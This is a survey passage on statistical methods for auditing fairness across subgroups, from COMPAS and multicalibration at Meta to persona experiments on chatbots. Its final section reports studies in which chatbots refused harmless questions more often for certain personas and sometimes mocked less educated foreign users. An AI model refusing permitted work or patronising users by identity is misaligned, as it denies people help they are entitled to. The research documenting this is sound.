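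To flag subgroups, they test whether each one's disparity exceeds a tolerance and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the subgroups don't overlap or if the behaviour is a yes/no outcome, such as a refusal. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the target and that no subgroup is vanishingly small. In simulations on census data that estimated the target, the false discovery rate still stayed well below the 10% limit.

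Cherian and Candès's main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Cherian and Candès used ProPublica's data on 6,781 people to look for subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. They audited intersections of race, gender and age (58 according to the paper's introduction, 48 according to its results section) and held the false discovery rate to 10%. Among Black defendants, the method flagged younger subgroups. But it also flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, so the problem affected young defendants more generally, which a comparison by race alone would not have shown.

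They also tested the *positive predictive value*, the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. The method flagged unusually low values for women, women under 25 and white women under 25. The false discovery rate counts these as three findings, but each subgroup contains the next, so one disparity among white women under 25 could have produced all three.

### Testing against a tolerance

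With enough data, a test for exact equality will flag differences too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance, as Cherian and Candès do when flagging. Unlike them, they offer two separate tests. The first is for formally declaring a violation, so it limits false accusations. If the disparity equals the tolerance exactly, this test declares a violation 5% of the time, and for smaller disparities the chance falls towards zero as data accumulate. The second is for early warning, where missing a problem may be worse than investigating a false alert.

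The more sensitive of the paper's two screening tests is harder to justify. It pairs a subgroup's records at random and issues an alert if the sums of the pairs are clearly above the tolerance or the differences within pairs are unusually far from zero. But those differences have an expected value of zero however the model treats the subgroup, so they add only random alerts. In large samples, with the paper's settings, the procedure amounts to an ordinary test at the 8% level plus a 5% chance of a random alert, so it issues an alert 12.6% of the time when the disparity equals the tolerance. By the paper's formulas, running the formal test at the 12.6% level would work better. It would detect 44% of violations instead of 38% when the disparity is one standard error above the tolerance, and it would issue almost no alerts for subgroups well within the tolerance.

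Tang and colleagues measured the effect of the random alerts in simulations that divided 1,000 records among 26 separate subgroups and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. When no subgroup had any disparity, the sensitive test flagged at least one subgroup in 30% of audits, and the formal test never flagged any. When half the subgroups had twice the permitted disparity, the sensitive test found 58% of them and the formal test found 19%. On average, false flags made up 16% of the sensitive test's flags and 4% of the formal test's. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the sensitive test controls false flags, and they warn against treating an alert as proof of a violation.

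On the COMPAS data, the formal test shows with 90% confidence that the positive predictive value is at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. This bound exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3 points. Cherian and Candès had obtained a bound of 1.87 points, and Tang and colleagues present theirs as the stronger result. However, the higher bound is weak evidence of a better method, because Tang and colleagues used 2,174 people instead of 2,525, and their theory treats the rate for white defendants as almost exactly known, although they estimated it from the same data. Cherian and Candès account for the uncertainty in that rate by recomputing it in every resample.

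### Scanning every subset of attribute values

When a model treats several small, related groups badly, each group may have too few members for the problem to stand out, but pooling them can reveal it. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) search over all subgroups defined by choosing a set of values for each attribute, such as people under 30 or over 70 who speak Spanish or Portuguese. Ten attributes with four values each give $15^{10}$, or about 577 billion, such subgroups.

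Their method, the bias scan, compares predicted probabilities $p_i$ with outcomes $y_i$. It scores a subgroup $S$ by how much better the data fit if the true odds there are $q$ times the predicted odds:

$$\text{score}(S)=\max_q\Big[\log q\sum_{i\in S}y_i-\sum_{i\in S}\log(1-p_i+q\,p_i)\Big].$$

For modest errors, this score is roughly proportional to the number of members times the square of the average error, so it gives more weight to small subgroups with large errors than a mass-weighted measure does. For example, an average error of 20 points among 100 people scores higher than one of 5 points among 1,000, although the larger subgroup has the larger mass-weighted error.

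The scan improves the subgroup one attribute at a time, holding the others fixed. Because of a mathematical property of the score, the scan can sort an attribute's n values and find the best set of them by checking only n candidates. It cycles through the attributes until the score stops rising. The resulting subgroup may not be the best overall, so the scan may need several random starting points.

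To judge whether the highest score could be due to chance, Zhang and Neill generate artificial outcomes from the model's own predictions, so the predictions are correct for the artificial data. They run the same search on each artificial dataset and compare its highest score with the real one, which accounts for the huge number of subgroups searched. The test assumes that outcomes are independent, and the score is best suited to errors that shift the odds by the same factor throughout a subgroup.

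On COMPAS data for 6,172 people, the scan first found that the scores underweighted prior offences. Zhang and Neill corrected for this and scanned again. The new predictions put the reoffending rate for men under 25 at 50%, but the observed rate was 60%. For women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, the predicted rate was 38% and the observed rate was 21%. That result is based on 202 people and has a p-value of 0.035. The odd list of scores suggests that the search partly fitted noise, so the boundaries of this subgroup deserve less trust than the general finding about women.

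The finding about young men is compatible with the high false positive rates that Cherian and Candès found for defendants under 25. When a group has a high reoffending rate, many of its members are labelled high-risk, including some who don't reoffend, yet the predicted risk for the group can still be too low. The weather forecaster faced the same tension between calibration and equal error rates.

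Later work adapts the scan to other questions. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) extends it to false positive and true positive rates. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) compares a subgroup with its counterpart outside a protected class, such as Black women with other women, which the original scan can't do. This requires estimating what the model or the outcomes would look like without the bias, so mistakes in that estimate can create or hide a disparity.

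### Borrowing information from other subgroups

An auditor can keep small groups separate, rather than pooling them, and use data from the other groups to make each estimate more stable. Health researchers do this with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with invented data on 33,000 people in 384 combinations of sex, race, education, income and age. About a tenth of the combinations have fewer than ten people.

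The simplest model estimates the average for combination $j$, which has $n_j$ members, as

$$R_j\times(\text{its own average})+(1-R_j)\times(\text{the overall average}),\qquad R_j=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/n_j}.$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between combinations and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance among people within them. Statisticians call the pull towards the common value *shrinkage*. A fuller version shrinks each estimate towards the sum of the attributes' separate effects.

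Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests on average, and the true rates for different combinations have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If it refuses six of 25 people (24%) in one combination, $R_j$ is about 0.37 and the model estimates a refusal rate of 11%. With the same observed rate among 1,000 people, the estimate would be 23%.

This protects auditors from many false alarms, and it often improves accuracy. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on a model that predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients. The samples of 5,000 patients had 32 groups defined by race, age and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 members. One sample contained 620 women over 80, only six of them Hispanic. The regression can reproduce every group's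 raw rate, but a penalty pulls the estimates together unless the data support a difference. Its estimates were much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without understating the uncertainty.

These results are averages over many groups, and shrinkage can still hide a real disparity in one of them. MAIHDA assumes that the differences between combinations follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a chatbot that mistreats a single group. Suppose the chatbot refuses 24% of requests from one combination and 4% from each of the other 383. The variance between combinations is then only about 0.0001. If the mistreated combination has 25 members in the data, $R_j$ is about 0.06, and MAIHDA shrinks an observed refusal rate of 24% to an estimate of about 5%.

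Evans and colleagues warn that if most of the very small combinations belong to one minority, shrinkage pulls that minority's estimates towards the common pattern more than other groups'. An auditor can reduce this risk by reporting the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates.

### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result could show the model is treating them well. Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that a subgroup's refusal rate is below 9%. Even if the chatbot answers every request, the auditor needs at least 32 members. And if the true rate is 4%, the chance of seeing no refusals among 32 people is only 27%, so in practice the auditor needs many more. Evidence of a problem can come from far fewer people. If the true rate were 9% or lower, the chatbot would refuse both members of a group of two less than 1% of the time. (An auditor who tests many subgroups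 needs stronger evidence than this.)

The verdict on small groups therefore depends on what the auditor assumes before seeing any data. Himmelreich and colleagues derive two measures from their optimist test, which presumes that a model is fair, and their pessimist test, which presumes that it is unfair. The optimist measure is the highest level of accuracy that the data don't rule out for any group. The pessimist measure is the highest level that the data establish for every group. Both measures assess whether the model performs well enough for everyone, rather than equally well, and both apply the same standard to every group, whatever its share of the population.

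However, their formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model is right for three people out of three, the formula gives a lower limit of 100% on its accuracy, while an exact calculation gives 37%.

When many groups are tested, a test that assumes the model is fair until shown otherwise needs a correction, because every extra group is another chance to find a fair model unfair. A test that assumes the model is unfair until shown otherwise needs no correction if the only claim is that the model is good enough for *every* group. That claim is accepted only if every group passes, so accepting it wrongly would require a group that falls short to pass its own test by chance. A list of the individual groups that passed does need a correction, because every unfairly treated group is another chance to wrongly list a group as passing.

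### Who should bear the burden of proof

Cherian and Candès require stronger evidence for claims that a model performs well, while the formal test of Tang and colleagues does so for claims that a model breaks the limit. Both choices suit their purposes, since false reassurance can leave people exposed to harm and a false finding of violation can bring a company legal costs. When data are sparse, they may support neither claim. Tang and colleagues, for example, leave six race and age groups of women out of their COMPAS analysis because each had fewer than eight members.

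Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard shouldn't reward people for collecting less data. Mass-weighted disparities can do so, because they multiply a group's accuracy gap by its share of the data. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007, which passes a limit of 0.01. If further data collection raises the group's share to 20% and the accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the model fails.

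The optimist's test has a similar flaw, because a developer with no data on a group can't fail it. Himmelreich and colleagues tried both of their measures on 18 datasets, adding increasing amounts of data on the group that determined the result. Even the optimist's measure tended to improve. But they retrained the models on the added data, which may have made the models better. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a developer with a finished model could avoid failing the test by choosing not to gather more test data.

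This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, who can usually collect more data or write more test prompts. But no model could pass if developers had to provide proof for every possible subgroup, because even a large service has no users with many of the possible combinations of attributes. A more workable rule would name important subgroups in advance and require positive evidence for those, while using flags to look for problems in the rest. Subgroups with too little data would count as unresolved, and a regulator could require more testing where the stakes are high. But collecting more records means asking members of small minorities for sensitive information about themselves.

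## Experiments and deployments with prediction models

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on models that predict recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. With these records, they can measure false positive rates and calibration directly.

### The first experiments

Kearns and colleagues began with the Communities and Crime data, which describe 1,994 US communities by 122 features. Their model predicted which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, mostly racial statistics such as the share of residents in each racial group. The group family contained every halfspace over these 18 features.

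Training alternated between an auditor, which used linear regression to look for the subgroup with the largest weighted disparity in false positive rates, and a learner, which fitted a new classifier with a penalty for the disparities found so far. The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each prediction. Varying the permitted disparity produced models ranging from one that misclassified 12% of communities, with a weighted disparity of 0.025, to one that misclassified 21%, in which the auditor found no disparity. Predicting low crime everywhere would misclassify 30%.

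Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment on four datasets. They also trained models to equalise false positive rates only across groups defined by single attributes, to see whether this would also protect subgroups.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did single-attribute training also reduce subgroup disparities? |
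|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Partly |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Almost as much as subgroup training |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | Partly |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Not consistently |

On the Communities and Crime dataset, subgroup training cut the largest weighted disparity from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rose from 12% to 16%. If a subgroup's low-crime members make up 10% of all communities, the largest possible gap in false positive rates falls from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

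The auditor was a heuristic, so it could have missed larger disparities. To check, Kearns and colleagues reran the training with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured 400 subgroups by brute force. Before any correction, the largest disparity was 0.028, and 61% of the subgroups exceeded 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none exceeded 0.0028. This is good evidence that the heuristic works with two attributes, but it doesn't show how much the auditor misses with 18 attributes.

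All these results come from the records used to train the models. This matters most for the Student data, where subgroup training reduced the disparity to zero but raised error by 2 points. If half of the 396 students are true negatives and the model wrongly flags 30% of them, the measured disparity for a subgroup containing half the students has a standard error of about 0.008, so zero disparity in this sample is weak evidence of zero disparity among other students. Training was also unstable on some datasets. On Adult, it hadn't settled after 180,000 rounds, though it still produced some useful compromises along the way.

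Kim and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost on three tasks: detecting gender in photographs, diagnosing patients in partly simulated data, and predicting adults' incomes. In each task, the starting model did well overall but was biased against sizeable subgroups. The algorithm's corrections made the model more accurate for these subgroups, although the algorithm never received minority status as an input. It relied on other features correlated with group membership.

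In the photograph task, auditing worked better with an image representation learned without labels than with the classifier's own internal representation. One plausible reason is that a network trained only to detect gender discards information that would help explain its mistakes. An auditor may therefore do better with features that don't come from the audited model.

### When ordinary training is enough

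Ordinary training alone can make a model nearly multicalibrated. Most training methods minimise a loss such as squared error, and correcting a miscalibrated subgroup lowers that loss. Training a flexible model on enough data may therefore already make most of the large corrections.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. (In a conference summary, Hansen and colleagues reported 40,000 experiments on eight datasets and ten models.) For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as married people over 60, each with more than 0.5% of the data. The study therefore tested short lists of named groups, not exponentially large families.

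They scored each model by its calibration error in the worst subgroup. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts scores into ten bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the observed rate in each bin. A smoothed version replaces the bins with overlapping weighted averages. On MEPS, a US survey of medical care, the smoothed errors in the worst subgroup were:

| Starting model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Isotonic regression |
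|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Isotonic regression is an ordinary calibration method that ignores subgroups. It corrects each score without reversing the ranking of any two people.

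The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and no method gave them a statistically significant improvement. The other three improved a lot under the original algorithm. For naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent within each class, accuracy also rose from 71.4% to 83.5%, and isotonic regression achieved nearly the same gains.

The original algorithm reached exactly the same error and accuracy from all six starting models, probably because its best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none to train the starting model. If so, the algorithm replaced naive Bayes with a new predictor rather than repairing it.

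Three other tabular datasets gave similar results, with gains of at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. The exception was HMDA, a dataset of US mortgage applications, where post-processing reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07.

Post-processing works best on data that the model hasn't seen, but holding out data for it leaves less for training. For neural networks on HMDA, holding out 40% of the training data gave the lowest worst-group error, while holding out 10% gave the best accuracy, about 2 percentage points higher. Reusing the training data for post-processing avoids this trade-off and worked about as well on HMDA for most models, but on data about credit card defaults it often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1.

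Post-processing helped more with image and text classifiers. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in images of lymph node tissue. For a model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it further, to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying simple methods like isotonic regression first, because they are fast and need no tuning.

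The choice of error measure can also change which method looks best. For the decision tree on MEPS, isotonic regression reduced the binned worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.196 but raised the smoothed error from 0.166 to 0.186. That increase is within the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that isotonic regression showed an improvement only on the binned measure. On datasets with more than 100,000 examples, the same model was nearly always best on both measures.

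### Measuring multicalibration error in practice

A well-calibrated model can look miscalibrated on a small subgroup. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 people scores spread evenly over ten bins. Chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for 10,000 people. MEPS has roughly 10,000 records, so a subgroup with 0.5% of them has about 50 members, even before the researchers set aside data for training. Much of the remaining worst-group error of 0.08 to 0.10 in the table could therefore be noise.

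Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that avoids bins and adjusts for noise. Sort the $n_g$ members of a subgroup by score and find the stretch of neighbouring scores with the largest total error:

$$D_g=\max_{i\le j}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\Big|\sum_{k=i}^{j}\big(y_k-f(x_k)\big)\Big|.$$

The bank's scores of 0.1 and 0.9 should have been 0.3 and 0.7. These errors cancel over the whole subgroup, but the range containing only the low scores gives $D_g = 0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

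The next step is to divide $D_g$ by the amount of noise to expect if the model is perfectly calibrated:

$$\sigma_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n_g} f(x_k)\big(1-f(x_k)\big)}.$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, $D_g/\sigma_g$ averages at most about 1.6. Guy and colleagues take the largest value of $D_g/\sigma_g$ over all subgroups and multiply it by $\sigma$ for the whole population, which puts the result back on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subgroup's scores resemble everyone else's, this weights its error by the square root of its mass. For such a subgroup with 1% of users, it multiplies the error by 0.1, whereas weighting by mass would multiply it by 0.01.

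They demonstrate the measure with a model that predicts which Californian households own a tablet computer. The data cover 134,094 households, a quarter of them reserved for testing, and an algorithm generated about 1,000 subgroups with at least ten households each by splitting the population at random on its attributes. They compared the model before and after isotonic regression:

| | Before | After |
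|---|---|---|
| Error for the whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Largest noise-adjusted error in any subgroup | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest unadjusted error in any subgroup | 0.407 | 0.535 |

After adjustment for chance, the figures show that isotonic regression removed nearly all the overall error and most of the subgroup error, though some probably remains. The unadjusted figures show that it increased the error in the worst subgroup. This is less plausible, because chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.2 in the subgroups with those large values, and the search picks out the most extreme result.

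The adjustment can hide a more serious problem in a small subgroup while the whole population is badly calibrated, because the population's error then tends to determine the maximum. Guy and colleagues accept this because they expect developers to fix the largest problems first. An auditor looking for harm to minorities may prefer to see the error and its uncertainty for each subgroup separately.

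### MCGrad at Meta

Most multicalibration algorithms need a list of subgroups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that engineers at Meta struggled to write one. Their algorithm, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

MCGrad gives the trees the existing model's score as an extra feature. A leaf can then represent the kind of slice that multicalibration checks, such as "users under 30 in Brazil with scores between 0.2 and 0.3". Correcting the scores moves people into different slices, so MCGrad repeats this with the new scores. It stops when another round would increase the *log loss* (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) on held-out data.

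MCGrad removes the need to name groups, but small groups still get less protection. By default, every leaf must contain at least 160 training records, and the sum of $f(x)(1-f(x))$ in a leaf must be at least 20, which takes about 420 records when scores are around 5%. No leaf can separately correct a subgroup too small to meet these minimums. Like other decision trees, MCGrad's trees could also miss disparities that cancel out across attributes.

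Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million records, starting from a logistic regression each time. They measured the largest value of $D_g/\sigma_g$ over a large set of automatically generated subgroups, and over a short list of named ones. The average reductions were:

| Method | Generated subgroups | Named subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
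| Another tree-based multicalibration method | 12% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad has a large advantage when nobody has listed the groups, but only a small one over the best competitor when the groups are named. It had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for generated subgroups, but on only five for named ones. It also scales better than the original algorithm, needing about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with about 5,000.

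MCGrad lowered the log loss by 10% on average. Tax and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive with multicalibration algorithms and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. But the studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. The largest tabular dataset in the earlier study had about 200,000 records. Because $D_g/\sigma_g$ measures the strength of the evidence for an error, the same error scores ten times higher with 100 times as much data. The choice of logistic regression also matters, because adding trees to a linear model can improve its predictions for reasons that have little to do with subgroups.

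On one Meta platform, 27 live models already used boosted trees and Platt scaling, an ordinary calibration method. Meta ran an A/B test on each, splitting live traffic between the existing model and a version that used MCGrad. The MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 of the 27 tests, and Meta switched those models to it.

On a second platform, Meta evaluated models with and without MCGrad in two periods:

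| | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Change in ECE at the 90th percentile (worse results) | +8% | +26% |

Some models got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of them and attributed the declines mostly to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. They also warn that MCGrad can do harm when the population changes after training.

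MCGrad now runs on hundreds of Meta's models and makes more than a million predictions per second, so multicalibration is practical at a large scale. The evidence that MCGrad makes those models fairer is much weaker. The production figures measure accuracy and calibration over all users, and both can improve while predictions for some subgroup get worse. Meta also chose the models, ran the tests on its own data and reported the results. Outside researchers can rerun the public experiments with the published code, but they can't check the production results.

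### Medical predictors and incomplete outcomes

Medicine is an obvious application of multicalibration because doctors and patients act on individual risk scores. Barda and colleagues in Israel have published work on predicting COVID-19 deaths and on improving the calibration of risk predictors in subpopulations. Hansen and colleagues note that earlier practical studies like these mostly covered one or two datasets or small models.

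The same error matters more for rare diseases, where predicted risks are low. A 2-point error is serious when the predicted risk is 4% but trivial when it is 50%. *Proportional* multicalibration, which La Cava and colleagues developed for predicting hospital admissions, divides each error by the predicted risk, so a 2-point error at a risk of 4% counts as much as a 25-point error at 50%.

Medical records may confirm that some patients have a disease without showing who is free of it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration errors from such data. Suppose 10% of a population has a disease, and 30% of a representative sample of confirmed patients are women over 60. Women over 60 with the disease then make up 3% of the population. If women over 60 are 12% of the population and their average score is 20%, the model's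 predictions imply a figure of 2.4% instead. The difference, 0.006, is the subgroup's error weighted by its share of the population. Within the subgroup, the true rate is 25%, compared with the predicted 20%. Restricting both calculations to people with similar scores turns this check of multiaccuracy into one of multicalibration.

The estimate depends heavily on the overall rate of the disease. If the true rate were 8% instead of 10%, the expected share would be 0.3 × 8% = 2.4%, and the apparent error would vanish. The confirmed patients must also be representative of everyone with the disease. If doctors diagnose women over 60 less often than other patients with the same disease, the method will underestimate these women's risk and could miss the kind of unequal treatment an auditor wants to find.

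Futami and Ishida tested the method on four tabular datasets, with six kinds of model and ten random repetitions. For data like the medical example, their estimates mostly agreed well with estimates from complete labels. The estimates also worked for pairs of unlabelled samples with known, different shares of positive cases. They were less reliable for data consisting only of positive cases with confidence scores, probably because another model had to estimate those scores.

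The incomplete labels could also guide corrections to models, including an image classifier and a text classifier. Models trained on complete labels often had little error left to remove, as in the study by Hansen and colleagues. However, Futami and Ishida created the incomplete labels from fully labelled datasets, so their experiments don't test what happens when a hospital's confirmed cases are unrepresentative.

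Even complete records can contain unfair outcomes. Hansen and colleagues, Tax and colleagues, and Futami and Ishida all use the HMDA mortgage data, in which the outcome is whether a lender accepted the application. A model multicalibrated on these data would therefore also predict any unfair rejections.

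## Experiments that vary who the user appears to be

Auditors can send a chatbot counterfactual prompts, which change only what a request reveals about the user, and compare the answers. They can do this without a record of what the chatbot should have said, which doesn't exist, whereas loan records can show whether a borrower repaid. Researchers have compared refusals, accuracy and tone this way, and their results conflict.

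### How the design works

The auditor starts with requests whose proper answer doesn't depend on who asks, such as exam questions, and writes a cue for each identity, which may be a biography, a name or a line in dialect. The auditor then sends every request with every cue, and once with no cue, and compares the answers to each request.

Comparing answers to the same request under different identities removes much of the noise. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests under two identities, and the model refuses 30 under both, 25 only under the first and 5 only under the second. The refusal rates are 5.5% and 3.5%, a gap of 2 points. The 30 requests refused under both identities cancel out, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.5 points. If each identity had sent a different 1,000 requests, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

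The auditor can also write as many prompts for a rare subgroup as for a common one. However, the design measures only the model's reaction to the cue, not the effect of differences in what people ask. If immigrants ask more questions about visas and a chatbot refuses many of those, immigrants will get more refusals, but an experiment that gives everyone the same questions will find no gap. A cue also suggests more than one attribute. A biography in broken English suggests a nationality and perhaps a level of schooling, and it may read as a caricature. Few people introduce themselves before asking a question, although a chatbot with a memory feature may have a similar description stored.

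### Education, English proficiency and country

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short first-person biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,000 were science exam questions (the SciQ dataset) and 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The invented users included a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and Alexei, who has little schooling or English and lives in a Russian village. The researchers, all at MIT, counted an answer as a refusal if the model chose none of the options. The refusal rates were:

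| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude's refusal rate was almost the same for educated Americans, less educated Americans and educated foreigners. If the small effects of less education and foreign origin simply added up, Claude would have refused about 3.5% of questions from less educated foreigners, less than a third of the actual rate. An audit that checked one attribute at a time would find a gap for each, but would wrongly suggest that less educated Americans and educated foreigners also get more refusals.

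If each of the four kinds of user sent a quarter of the prompts, the less educated foreign users would have a mass-weighted disparity of 0.014. In a real service where they were 2% of users, their disparity would be about 0.0015.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In one comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had nearly identical wording and hobbies. On the science questions, less education lowered Claude's accuracy from 94.1% to 91.7% for the American user and from 94.8% to 69.3% for the Iranian one. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so they may explain part of the drop. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison.

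The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users and for the other models. This is a share of refusals, so it is at most a few percent of all answers. In one reply, Claude declined to say when ovulation occurs because the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and cars. It had answered the same question correctly for other users.

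Some of the mockery may have occurred because Claude mistook the user's biography for a role to play. The prompt contained only a first-person introduction and a question, and several of the quoted replies are also in the first person. In one, Claude talks about its own limited schooling in an exaggerated rural accent. A user would still find such a reply insulting, but the fix would be different. The count of refusals may also include some answers. One reply quoted as condescending correctly tells Alexei that the diagram is a bar graph, so either the examples include replies that weren't refusals or the scoring missed some answers.

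These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have rerun the whole experiment on current ones and published the results. The closest recent work covers only English proficiency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for help with writing, translated the Chinese ones into English of varying quality, and gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models. They rated the English from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and organisation. An extra point on one of these scales raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

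The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but their answers were less well organised when the prompts were. This is good evidence that less fluent users get somewhat worse help. It is weaker evidence that models react to the *user*, because a badly organised prompt may convey less of what the person wants. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

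### Fifteen personas and sixteen models

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Each persona had one attribute, such as "a Black person" or "a Muslim person". The prompts asked how such a person would label a text, for example how offensive they would find it, so the persona wasn't the user.

Fifteen personas and nine prompt wordings give 135 versions of each text. With about 12,700 texts, a complete test would take 1.7 million prompts per model. The researchers instead used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing ten versions of each text at random, for a total of about 127,000 prompts. Random draws give each persona a similar mix of texts and wordings, so the averages are comparable. On the offensiveness task, each persona got about 3,100 prompts per model, enough for a standard error below 1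 percentage point. An auditor could sample combinations of attributes the same way, but each combination would appear less often.

On average, the models refused 14.7% of offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of politeness prompts and 1.4% of prompts about whether one sentence logically follows from another. Personas clearly affected refusals on the offensiveness task. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refused 13.2% of prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Averaged across all three tasks, the models refused most often for Black personas (14.7%) and white personas (12.3%), and least often for able-bodied personas (4.2%). The high rate for white personas suggests that any mention of race made these models more likely to refuse. A model might also reasonably decline to guess what a whole race finds offensive.

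Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, and that the choice of model and task matters more than the persona. Their data fit a trend with model age better than one with capability, although the Gemma family is an exception. Refusals on the offensiveness task fell from 87% for Llama 2 13B to 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, which is newer but smaller. In Gemma, they rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13.2% for its 9B successor. All 16 models tested are small or medium-sized open-weight models that are now old, so the trend is weak evidence about the large commercial chatbots of late 2026.

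### Tone when the model answers everyone

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked for career advice under eight identities that combined age, gender and whether the user was US-born or an immigrant. They sent 30 requests per identity to a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 70B. Neither model refused any request, but 30 requests per identity are too few to rule out a refusal rate of up to about 9% for any one identity.

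They then counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and used word lists and a sentiment program to measure tone. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women, and Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

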